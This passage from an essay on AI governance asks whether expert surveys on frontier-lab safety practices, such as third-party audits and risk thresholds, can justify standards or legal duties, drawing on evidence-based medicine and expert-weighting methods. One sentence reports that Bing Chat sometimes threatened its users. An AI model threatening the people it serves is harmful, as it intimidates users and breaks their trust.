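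ISO's work on AI shows why this route can create a false sense of safety. One of its technical reports describes ways to measure bias but does not define fairness. Another says an AI system that automates a human activity should not perform worse than people, without specifying whether this refers to speed, accuracy or something else. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, does allow certification, but it requires each organisation to define its own data quality requirements. A customer who sees the certificate may assume that an independent body set those requirements, when the company set them itself.

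Laux and colleagues identify three ways in which tracking consensus can fail. The drafters may search badly, for instance by consulting biased or incomplete sources. They may find the right source and misread it. Or they may find no agreement and leave the question open, so developers and users have to answer it. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) likewise predicts that developers and users will have to decide how to balance one fundamental right against another. Operators may then take the blame for a system's failures although they had little influence over its design.

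The same thing could happen if someone built a standard from the existing expert surveys. Its drafters could truthfully write that experts agree on third-party audits, but not that they agree on how much risk an auditor should tolerate. The companies or their auditors would have to decide that themselves, and the 98% agreement on audits would make their decision look more settled than it was.

Laux and colleagues propose a third route, which they call "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would specify the minimum tests a provider must run, the records it must keep and the results it must publish. Decisions about acceptable trade-offs would be left to bodies with the legitimacy and local knowledge to make them, such as the organisation using the system or a national authority. People affected by the system could also request the documents. A hospital, for example, could compare a diagnostic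 tool's error rates across patient groups and decide whether they were acceptable on its own wards.

Disclosure works well for a tool that a particular hospital uses, but less well for a frontier model. If criminals use the model to attack a power grid, the victims may live in a country where nobody chose to use it. A national or international authority therefore has to decide whether the model can be released, and disclosure gives that authority evidence but doesn't determine how much risk to allow. Inductive risk also returns, because someone has to choose which tests every provider must run.

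### What the experts said about their own role

The 2025 thresholds survey asked experts directly who should decide. Between 126 and 128 people rated each of five arrangements for setting thresholds:

| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement (M) |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
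| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The statement that companies alone should decide had the lowest score of the 98 in the survey. This is probably because respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (M = 1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (M = 1.44). The panels they favoured would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. They were not asked about a panel made up only of experts.

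These answers support part of the public authority view. Respondents did not want industry to decide, but they did not want governments to decide alone either. A stakeholder panel has a wider membership than a group of specialists, but voters do not elect it, and someone has to choose its members. Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss applies equally to the representative of a charity or a trade association.

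Respondents were also cautious about how much influence the public should have. They supported taking input from academic and research institutions (M = 1.43) much more strongly than from the public (M = 0.66). Some warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute meaningfully. A defender of public authority would reply that people do not need that knowledge to say how much danger they are willing to accept.

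Schuett and colleagues also asked what risk thresholds should be based on. Respondents gave similar, moderate support to expert opinion (M = 0.63), thresholds from other safety-critical industries (M = 0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (M = 0.59). So the experts rated their own opinions as only one reasonable basis among several. They were neutral about revealed preferences (M = -0.02), meaning the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. One good reason to doubt this basis is that drivers choose to drive and benefit from the journey, whereas a developer imposes risk on people who may get nothing from its model.

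Respondents gave more support (M = 0.90) to a rule that many safety regulators already use, under which a company facing a middling level of risk must add safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than the Hand formula because the word "grossly" gives extra weight to safety. The respondents' support for the principle does not determine how much extra weight safety should get, which is a political choice.

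### Delegation

Defenders of expert standards can reply that democracies routinely delegate technical rules. A legislature can authorise a committee of engineers, much as a patient authorises a surgeon. Few people want a parliament to vote on the thickness of boiler walls. For decades, the European Commission has asked standards bodies to write product rules, and *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the EU's Court of Justice recognises this delegation.

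This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every binding rule needs its own vote. It is also consistent with Estlund's argument, because the engineers are chosen for their expertise but get their authority only from the legislature, which can withdraw it.

The difficulty for this view is deciding how much a legislature can delegate. Almost everyone agrees on the aim of boiler standards, which is to prevent explosions. But *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that the questions governments are leaving to AI standards bodies are far from purely technical, and that nobody should expect consensus on them. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the EU had never used its product-safety standards to certify compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act.

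Supervision is also weak. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that consumer groups struggle to afford to take part in writing standards, and that the European Parliament has no binding veto over them. Unver adds in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that the standards are formally voluntary but have regulatory force in practice, so experts make important value judgments outside the usual channels of democratic accountability.

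Delegation to experts is easier to defend when the legislature has already made the main value judgment. A statute could set the highest acceptable probability of a given kind of catastrophe and leave experts to decide which tests would show that a model meets that limit. If the statute required only that models be "safe", the experts would also have to choose the acceptable level of risk.

### Letting survey data into the procedure

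Another reply accepts that survey answers cannot decide what the law should be, but holds that they should inform the decision. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach when they have adjusted their moral principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, adapt the idea to public policy. Policymakers would treat data about people's attitudes as one input, and look for a policy that fits both those attitudes and defensible ethical principles.

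Their case study is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. It showed people a car whose brakes had failed and asked whom it should spare. Millions of people made about 40 million decisions. They tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also somewhat preferred to spare people of higher social status.

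If policymakers copied these results, they would require cars to favour executives over homeless people. Savulescu and colleagues argue that such preferences cannot directly inform policy, but that policymakers should not disregard them either. The preference for saving more lives fits several ethical theories and is a plausible basis for a rule. The preference for high-status people conflicts with the principle that lives have equal worth, so policymakers should reject it however many people share it. Age is a harder case because reasonable principles support both sides, so the data might legitimately influence the rule.

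Policymakers could use expert surveys in a similar process. They would treat the 98% support for audits as the considered judgement of people who know the technology, then test that judgement against accident data, the cost to small companies, the views of people exposed to the risk, and principles about imposing danger on others. They might keep the recommendation, narrow it to the most capable models, or drop it.

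For this to work, policymakers would need the experts' reasons, which the 2023 scores don't include. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue similarly that referendum results are often too coarse to capture the reasoning behind people's votes. A survey that asked respondents what would change their minds would be more useful than one that recorded only how strongly they agreed.

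Someone also has to run the process and decide when the principles and judgements fit together well enough. A committee of philosophers has no more right to bind a developer than a committee of engineers does, so a legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, would have to adopt the committee's proposal before anyone could enforce it.

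## The view that standards should rest on measured effects

A legislature can make an audit rule binding, but the audits might still prevent no accidents. Some people therefore think that nobody should require a safety practice until its effects have been measured, and that expert opinion is at best a stopgap. They can point to medicine, which has the longest record of checking professional opinion against results.

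### What happened when doctors tested their practices

Around 1990, evidence-based medicine began to replace an approach that relied on doctors' accumulated experience. Its best evidence usually comes from randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. American and European heart societies now grade the evidence behind each recommendation in their guidelines. The top grade requires several trials or one large one, and the bottom grade is for expert opinion.

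*Scientific evidence underlying the ACC/AHA clinical practice guidelines* (Tricoci, Allen and colleagues, 2009) counted how many American recommendations had each grade. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) repeated the count ten years later and added European guidelines. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) gives the newest count.

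| Guidelines | Recommendations | Several trials or one large trial | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, current in 2008 (Tricoci and colleagues) | 2,711 | 12% | 46% |
| American, current in 2019 (Fanaroff and colleagues) | 2,930 | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| European, current in 2019 (Fanaroff and colleagues) | 3,399 | 14.2% | 54.8% |
| American and European, 2013–2024 (Gomes and colleagues) | 10,923 | 14.1% | 46.0% |

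Cardiology is a wealthy field with decades of trials behind it, yet almost half its recommendations rest on opinion, including many firm instructions. Fanaroff and colleagues found that 38% of American recommendations that doctors should or should not do something were based on opinion, and only 13% on the best evidence.

Guideline recommendations labelled "expert opinion" sometimes rest on evidence. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* examined 907 recommendations with that label and found that 91% gave no reason for using it. When the guidelines did cite evidence, it most often came from studies of a somewhat different question. For example, a panel might apply the results of a trial in middle-aged men to elderly women.

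Recommendations based on opinion also change more often. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) followed 619 strong American recommendations into the next edition of each guideline. The new editions kept 90.5% of those based on several trials but 73.7% of those based on opinion. According to Health Data Management's *Trials-Based Cardiac Best Practices Stand Test of Time*, new studies seldom caused a downgrade, and many downgrades may have come from experts interpreting the same research differently. These changes show that opinion is unstable, but not whether the earlier or the later opinion was right.

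Trials of treatments that doctors already use are a better test. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a lesser treatment, 138 (38%) confirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

A follow-up, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 such reversals, about 24% of the 1,644 trials of established practices it covered. One reversal concerned wearable fitness trackers, which many people had adopted to lose weight. In the trial, people given a tracker lost significantly less weight than those without one.

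### What these rates imply for AI

The share of recommended AI safety practices that are useless may be lower than 24% or 40%, because researchers do not choose practices to test at random. They have more reason to test a practice that somebody already doubts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 practices are useless, and that researchers test half of the useless ones but only a tenth of the others. They would test 50 useless practices and 90 useful ones, so about 36% of the tested practices would fail even though only 10% of all practices are useless. Journal editors may add to this effect by preferring surprising results. A reversed practice was also not necessarily harmful, only no better than the alternative, which might be cheaper or gentler.

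There is reason to be more pessimistic about expert opinion on AI, however. Doctors were wrong about the reversed treatments even though they had used them on many patients and seen the results. The experts who endorsed outside audits in 2023 had seen very few audits, so it is hard to see why their opinions should be more reliable than the doctors' were.

The medical record therefore suggests only that competent professionals can widely accept a practice that does no good. Someone who wants to require audits needs a reason to think they work beyond the fact that experts favour them. But medicine does not support the strict rule that nobody should recommend anything before testing it, since cardiologists routinely recommend untested treatments.

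### What experts have seen and what they conclude

Guideline writers have thought hard about how to use experts when research is missing. Many follow GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. In *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, Schünemann, Zhang, Oxman and a group made up largely of GRADE members distinguish expert evidence from expert opinion. Expert evidence is what the expert has observed, while expert opinion is a conclusion that may or may not follow from those observations.

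Their example is a surgeon who reports having operated on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of the disease. That report is evidence, whereas a claim by the surgeon that the operation is effective would be an opinion. Separating the two lets other people see the weakness in the inference. Prostate cancer often grows slowly, so many of the 100 patients might have survived without surgery.

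Experts give only an opinion when they rate the survey statement that laboratories should commission third-party audits. The same is true when they answer Uuk and colleagues' question about whether audits would effectively reduce risk, though that question is closer to a factual one. An expert's evidence about audits would look more like this invented example: "I worked on 12 audits. In four of them we found a dangerous capability that the company's own tests had missed, and in two of those four the company delayed the release." A respondent who had never seen an audit could strongly agree that laboratories should commission them, but could not provide evidence of this kind.

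For a guideline on a rare and often fatal clotting disorder, Schünemann and colleagues had specialists report on a structured form how many patients they had seen and how large they thought the effect of each treatment was. The guideline's developers combined the answers, treated them like a series of case reports, and rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. They still used it because doctors had to treat these patients, and each doctor's own memory was even less reliable.

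Researchers could send a similar form to everyone who has audited an AI model. It might ask how much access the auditors had, what they found, what the company changed, and whether anyone later found a problem they had missed. The answers would have weaknesses, because people remember their successes, auditors have a financial interest in audits, and companies might not let auditors report everything. Schünemann and colleagues expect their method to reduce the weight that panels give to experts, and they recommend it only where research is unavailable or inadequate.

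They also deny that expert opinion is evidence at all. This position and the view that lawmakers should treat agreement among experts as evidence can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they suit people in different situations. A legislator who can't examine what the experts know has some reason to trust their conclusion. A panel that can examine it should judge the observations directly, because counting the experts' conclusion too would count the same observations twice.

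Even with better evidence, people would still need to agree on standards. In *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2019), Djulbegovic and Guyatt argue that the usual contrast between evidence-based and consensus-based guidelines is misleading, because both kinds require consensus. A trial might show that chemotherapy prolongs life slightly and makes patients very ill, but people still have to decide whether the treatment is worth it. An exact measurement of how much audits reduce risk would support the reliability premise, but people would still have to decide whether the audits are worth it.

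Panels seem to overreach when they rely on consensus alone. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) examined American guidelines on heart disease and cancer. Where the evidence was poor, heart panels using consensus issued a strong recommendation 58% of the time, compared with 38% for panels using an evidence-based method. In the cancer guidelines, the figures were 32% and 27%. Some of these strong recommendations were justified despite the poor evidence, but the odds of an unjustified one were 2.6 times as high with consensus in the heart guidelines and about five times as high in the cancer guidelines, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

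### Whether regulation should wait for evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, he said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, made a more careful case that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. This caution is sensible, since a strict rule based on a mistaken fear could cost a great deal and be hard to repeal.

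Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can stop people from ever getting that evidence. AI companies hold much of it, and they have reasons to avoid sharing it or even writing it down. If regulators must wait for proof of harm, a company can delay regulation by not looking for harm. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help someone sue them.

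Other industries have asked for more evidence to gain time. In 1965, a doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped it play down the dangers of smoking, later said that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay". This is overstated, because the same demand has helped rid medicine of useless treatments. The tobacco case shows that people can misuse a call for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one about AI is doing so.

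In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, for example by making them keep records. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 regulatory goals of this kind, including a register of the most advanced models, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and independent third-party risk assessments.

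On this argument, a legislature could require audits without first showing that they prevent accidents. It would need to show only that auditors are likely to learn something worth the cost. That is much easier to show, and the experts' support for audits is more persuasive evidence for it, since people who work with these models should have a fair idea of what an outsider could find out about them.

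However, audits are harder to justify than most of the other measures. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an audit can be expensive, and if a company may not release its model until the auditor has finished, the rule also restricts the company. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already publicly committed to risk assessments, but that does not help a smaller company that has made no such commitment.

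Audit reports would also describe the models without showing whether audits make companies safer. Finding that out requires comparing audited companies or models with similar ones that were not audited. A legislature could make this possible by phasing in the requirement and choosing at random which eligible models are audited first. Regulators could then compare the number of incidents in the two groups before extending the rule to everyone.

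The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Many supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Not all of them insist on trials. Bommasani, for example, counts theory and simulations as rigorous evidence if the methods are transparent, replicable and sound.

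People who want standards to rest on measured effects still differ over what to do while the evidence is missing. That choice involves inductive risk, because it depends on whether a harmful delay or a pointless rule would be the worse mistake, so they need to make a value judgement too.

### Harms too rare or too new to count

For the worst harms, the evidence may never arrive in time. Suppose that each frontier developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in any year, and that audits would halve it. The number of company-years that a trial needs in each group is roughly

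$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accident rates without and with audits. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 reflect the usual choices of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, *n* is about 4,700. If there were ten companies in each group, the trial would take about 470 years.

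Medicine allows for emergencies of this sort. Under GRADE, a strong recommendation on weak evidence can be appropriate in five situations, one of which is a life-threatening condition. Yao and colleagues give the example of blastomycosis, a fungal infection that can spread through the body and kill. Doctors have good evidence that the drug amphotericin is more toxic than the alternative, but only weak evidence that it saves more lives. A guideline panel still strongly recommended it because patients might otherwise die.

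The case for audits is only partly similar. Supporters could argue that audits also have a known cost and an uncertain benefit, and that the harm they might prevent is catastrophic. But doctors know that blastomycosis kills people and are unsure only about the treatment, while experts disagree about both the size of the danger from AI catastrophes and the remedy. The exception is also easy to abuse, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile to someone who imagines a bad enough disaster.

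Even so, people rarely have to rely on judgement alone. Scientists used theory to predict damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it. Other scientists could check the theory, and the prediction prompted others to look for the damage. A regulator could measure some of the steps by which an AI audit might prevent a catastrophe. For example, it could hide dangerous flaws in test models and count how many the auditors find. If auditors found 60% of them and companies repaired 80% of what auditors found, audits would remove 48% of the hidden flaws. Experts would still have to judge how closely real flaws resemble the hidden ones, but they would no longer have to guess the whole effect.

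These partial measures can mislead. In 2008, American regulators approved the drug bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer under an accelerated programme, which accepts early signs of benefit. Later research showed that it did not help patients live longer, and the regulators withdrew that approval in 2011. Auditors might likewise become good at finding planted flaws while missing the ones that matter. The legislature should therefore have to review any rule based on such evidence by a set date. In cardiology, recommendations based on opinion have not lasted as long as those based on trials, which suggests that rules based on opinion need earlier review.

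### Weighting experts by what they get right

When judgement has to fill a gap, it helps to know whose judgement is good. A Delphi study lets experts reconsider their answers but does not check them against facts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does, called the classical model, which analysts have used for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

Along with the questions of interest, the analyst asks some whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible values into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into the respective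 bands.

The calibration score *C* measures how well the results fit that pattern. If there are *N* test questions, $p_i$ is the expected share of true values in band *i*, and $s_i$ is the actual share, then

$$C = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

This is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. (Here $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, and an empty band adds nothing to the sum.) The information score *I* is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cutoff, here 0.05.

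In a hypothetical example, three experts answer ten test questions and then estimate the probability that mandatory audits would at least halve the number of serious incidents. The band counts, information scores and estimates are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Expert | True values in each band | Calibration (*C*) | Information (*I*) | Final weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
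| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% | 30% |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% | 40% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% | 90% |

Expert C is the most enthusiastic about audits and gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when only one should have. The simple average of the three estimates is 53%, while the weighted average is 34% because it gives C no weight. In an ordinary survey, C's confidence would have counted as strong agreement.

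The method has two limits. First, with only ten questions, A would have scored the same as B if two of the true values had fallen in different bands. Second, the test questions have to resemble the real one. Someone who can predict how many flaws auditors will find next year may be no better than others at judging whether audits prevent catastrophes.

None of the four main survey teams used Cooke's model or asked questions with known answers. They could not have applied the model to most of their statements, such as "laboratories should commission audits", because it works only for quantities that someone can eventually check. To use it, researchers would first have to ask about the effects of audits, such as what share of hidden flaws auditors will find in a given test, and then run the test.

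## Does agreeing with a statement mean endorsing a duty?

Someone who strongly agrees that AGI labs should commission third-party model audits may want a law requiring audits, or may simply think they are a good idea. A legislator looking for advice can use either opinion. A court that took its standard of care from the profession would need to know which precautions no competent developer leaves out, and neither opinion establishes that. What respondents meant by "should" therefore matters a great deal if professional opinion defines the duty of care, and somewhat less if expert agreement is only evidence.

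### Agreement in principle

In 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two evaluators to assess the 2023 survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both rated it highly and thought it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

In the Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the evaluator calls the paper insightful but finds it hard to tell from abstract agreement what would happen in practice. Respondents could agree with each statement in principle without facing the trade-offs that real rules involve. For instance, the evaluator asks whether they would still support audits or red teaming that significantly delayed a release.

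The second evaluator thought that agreement "could indicate a host of different things", according to *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, and wanted the stated results to reflect such caveats. This evaluator also noted that laboratory staff rated some statements that came from the laboratories' own practices. An employee who agrees that laboratories should do what their own laboratory already does may just be approving of the status quo, so their agreement is little evidence that they would want the law to punish a company for abandoning that practice.

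This objection is stronger for some practices than for others. By 2023 the leading laboratories were already assessing risks before deployment, using red teams, and working on dangerous capability evaluations. They had mostly not tried third-party audits yet, so respondents who supported audits were asking for something new.

Schuett and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They list the missing reasons and dates among the survey's limitations. Abstract wording probably helped to produce the high agreement, but they call that agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others can make the widely supported practices concrete and write them into rules. They also hope that laboratories will follow best practices voluntarily.

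A standards committee with time for five topics could sensibly use the survey to set its agenda, starting with practices that 98% of specialists favour. But citing the 98% in support of the finished rule is a problem, because some of those specialists may object to its details.

### How support changes with the wording

Some statements in the 2023 survey apply a general idea to a particular case, so the survey offers a rough test of how much support an idea might lose when details are added. The table compares two general statements with more specific ones.

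| AGI labs should... | Strongly agreed | Agreed in total | Mean (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| take extensive measures to assess risks from powerful models before deploying them | 92% | 98% | 1.9 |
| treat significant updates like new models, and repeat the risk assessment | 45% | 80% | 1.1 |
| treat internal uses, such as writing code, like external ones, and assess the risks first | 28% | 78% | 1.0 |
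| establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment | 82% | 98% | 1.8 |
| deploy powerful models in stages | 49% | 92% | 1.3 |
| not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is sufficiently safe | 57% | 84% | 1.3 |
| strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an interface the company controls | 45% | 76% | 1.2 |

Almost everyone strongly agreed that laboratories should assess risks before deployment, but fewer than half strongly agreed that they should do so again after a significant update. Only 28% strongly agreed that they should do so before using a model internally, although just 36 people answered that optional question. These answers can be consistent, since someone may reasonably think that a new model needs an extensive assessment and an updated one needs a lighter check. However, a law has to state whether it covers updates and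 internal use, and a legislature cannot tell from the 98% figure how many experts would support a rule that covered them.

The general statements also contain words that make them hard to reject. Few people would oppose "appropriate" safety restrictions, because anyone who dislikes a particular restriction can call it inappropriate. Someone who thinks today's models need almost no restrictions could strongly agree, and so could someone who would keep those models from the public. The statement on the controlled interface is softer in another way, since under it laboratories need only "strongly consider" the practice. Schuett and colleagues think agreement might have been even lower without those words.

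Support for outside scrutiny varied too. 59% agreed with a proposal that researchers from other laboratories scrutinise powerful models before deployment. The mean response was 0.7, compared with 1.8 for audits by an unnamed third party. This matters for an audit law because many of the people best able to examine a frontier model work for its developer's rivals.

Respondents were selective about which statements they agreed with, although they had about 13 seconds for each, or 22 if they answered only the 30 compulsory ones. A quarter answered "I don't know" when asked whether laboratories should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, a general system for managing an organisation's risks. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many had not heard of the two frameworks given as examples. Respondents who admitted not knowing about one practice probably had some idea of what they were endorsing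 in the others.

Experts' answers on pausing also depended on how researchers put the question. In 2023, respondents gave a mean rating of 1.6 to the statement that laboratories should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". In the 2025 thresholds survey, the comparable means were 1.27 for pausing when a red line is crossed and 0.83 for pausing when a capability threshold is exceeded without adequate safeguards.

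The two surveys had different respondents and were more than a year apart, so the fall from 1.6 could have causes other than wording. The difference between 1.27 and 0.83 is better evidence because both figures come from the same survey, but the two statements differ in substance as well as wording. A red line by definition marks something unacceptable, so someone who accepts the definition has nearly agreed that the company should stop.

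A related statement was about using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development. Schuett and colleagues found that it divided respondents more than any other statement except the one on defining thresholds by training compute. About 22% neither agreed nor disagreed. Experts thus seem to agree that a company should stop if the risks are high enough, but disagree about how to decide when they are.

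A questionnaire can also encourage agreement by what it leaves out. The thresholds survey never explicitly asked whether thresholds were an appropriate way to govern AI, and the researchers warn that this may have suggested thresholds were desirable. Some participants questioned the whole approach in the comment boxes. In the 2023 survey, all 50 statements recommended a safety practice, so anyone inclined to agree with whatever they read would have raised every score.

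The public consultation that accompanied the thresholds survey asked participants what requirements "should be imposed" on systems that exceed a threshold, without giving them a list to choose from. Of the 45 participants, 15 suggested continuous monitoring with testing, 13 suggested accountability or liability requirements, and only five proposed mandatory third-party evaluation through licensing or certification. People forget to mention things they would support if asked, so five out of 45 surely understates support for mandatory audits. But these five meant that audits should be compulsory, and the 2023 scores cannot show whether any respondent meant that.

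### Four readings of "should"

People can agree with a statement while understanding it differently. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), AI safety experts interpreted the questions somewhat differently, so they often answered subtly different ones. Technical terms create the same problem. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 proposed safety measures from 13 documents and found that people use "red teaming" and "risk management" widely, but with different ideas of who should act, what they should do and how it reduces risk.

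"Should" is harder to pin down than either term, because a glossary would not settle it. A respondent who agrees that laboratories should commission audits might mean any of the following:

- Audits would be good. A laboratory that commissions one deserves credit, but one that doesn't has done nothing wrong.
- Audits are prudent. They protect the company from lawsuits, embarrassment and expensive mistakes.
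- Audits are morally required. A company that releases a powerful model without one wrongs the people it puts at risk.
- Audits ought to be law. The state should compel companies to commission them and punish those that refuse.

Laboratories have good commercial reasons to protect themselves against industrial espionage, so agreement with the 2023 statement that they should do so (M = 1.6) may be only business advice. The statement that laboratories should notify people whom a model will harm (M = 0.9) sounds more like a moral claim. Schuett and colleagues defined the practices as "internal policies, processes, and organizational structures", which may have led respondents to think about good management more than about law.

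The rating scale does not separate these readings, because it measures how strongly people agree with a claim, not how strong the claim is. Most dentists would strongly agree that adults should floss, but hardly any would want to fine those who don't. "Somewhat agree" is also ambiguous, since it could come from someone who is sure that audits are mildly useful or from someone who suspects that they are a moral duty.

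The step from a moral duty to a legal one needs a separate argument. A person may think newspapers ought to correct their mistakes but oppose a law requiring corrections because officials might abuse it. Similarly, an expert may think a developer acts wrongly by skipping an audit but doubt that a regulator could tell a good auditor from a bad one.

The survey could understate support for legal requirements as well as overstate it. Suppose an audit delays a release by two months, and a company that delays alone loses its customers to a less careful rival. An expert might deny that any single company has a duty to wait, but support a law that makes all of them wait. For the same reason, this expert might disagree with "AGI labs should avoid large jumps in capability" and still vote for a rule against such jumps.

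There is some evidence that specialists wanted more than voluntary practice. The need for enforcement was a central theme at the 21-person workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside the 2023 survey. Participants suggested third-party audits to check that laboratories followed best practices, and they mentioned binding regulation as one way to put pressure on companies. Two of the practices that survey respondents proposed were also compulsory: mandatory standards for interpretability (how well people can understand a model's inner workings) and forcing laboratories to combine several models of limited size instead of building ever larger ones. However, the researchers reworded these proposals, so the compulsion may not have been in the originals.

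Many of the 50 people who endorsed audits would probably have supported some kind of legal requirement, but the survey's results are compatible with all of them wanting one or none of them wanting one. This is a serious gap for the duty-of-care view, because people do not breach a duty by failing to do something that would merely have been good. The gap matters less to a legislator who treats the survey as evidence, since even the weakest reading of the results gives a reason to look into audits.

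### What people endorse and what their companies do

If people usually carried out the practices they endorsed, that would suggest they felt bound by them. The best evidence comes from research on "responsible AI", a broad term for efforts to make AI systems fair, transparent, private and safe. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 interview, survey and other studies of people who work on AI in companies. Five of the paper's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

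In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their work. More recent studies describe wider awareness, specialised jobs and more routine testing. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and by the second interview they saw a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

However, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often did not give this work priority over other AI development. Practitioners described small teams, short deadlines and resistance from managers when their work would cost money or delay a launch. More than 100 studies found that the available policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract for day-to-day use. The statements in the 2023 list are at least as abstract, so they may be just as hard to put into practice.

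Even a written requirement may change little. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, studies found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or qualified staff. Some practitioners feared that their own procedures were turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues call the general problem "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up the committees and produces the documents that a regulator expects without changing what it builds.

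People who endorse responsible AI work often do not control the budget, so they can be sincere and still unable to act. This explanation for the gap between what they endorse and what their companies do seems at least as likely as the sceptical one, that people endorse the work without being committed to it. Practitioners in several studies used existing or expected regulation to persuade their managers to fund the work. A legal duty would help these people, and the gap is a reason to consider one. But practitioners also complained about rules that add paperwork without reducing harm, so knowing that someone values a practice does not tell us whether they would welcome a particular law about it.

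The review leaves an important gap because most of its studies concerned older kinds of AI, such as systems that make predictions about people. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies may differ from the rest of the industry in either direction, because they employ more safety specialists than most companies but are also under intense pressure to release new models.

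### A better questionnaire

Researchers could remove much of this uncertainty by asking more precise questions. The 2023 statement on audits said only that laboratories should commission them before deploying powerful models. A better version would begin with a specific case, such as this invented one:

A company wants to release a general-purpose model that is more capable than any it has released. A regulator assigns an auditor with no financial ties to the company. The auditor tests the model for four weeks with full access. The audit costs the company $5 million and delays the release by six weeks. If the auditor finds a dangerous capability that the company has not guarded against, the company must fix the problem before releasing the model.

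The respondent would then answer several questions:

1. Out of 100 such audits, how many would find a serious problem that the company's own tests had missed?
2. If no law required the audit, would a company that skipped it be acting unwisely, acting wrongly towards other people, both or neither?
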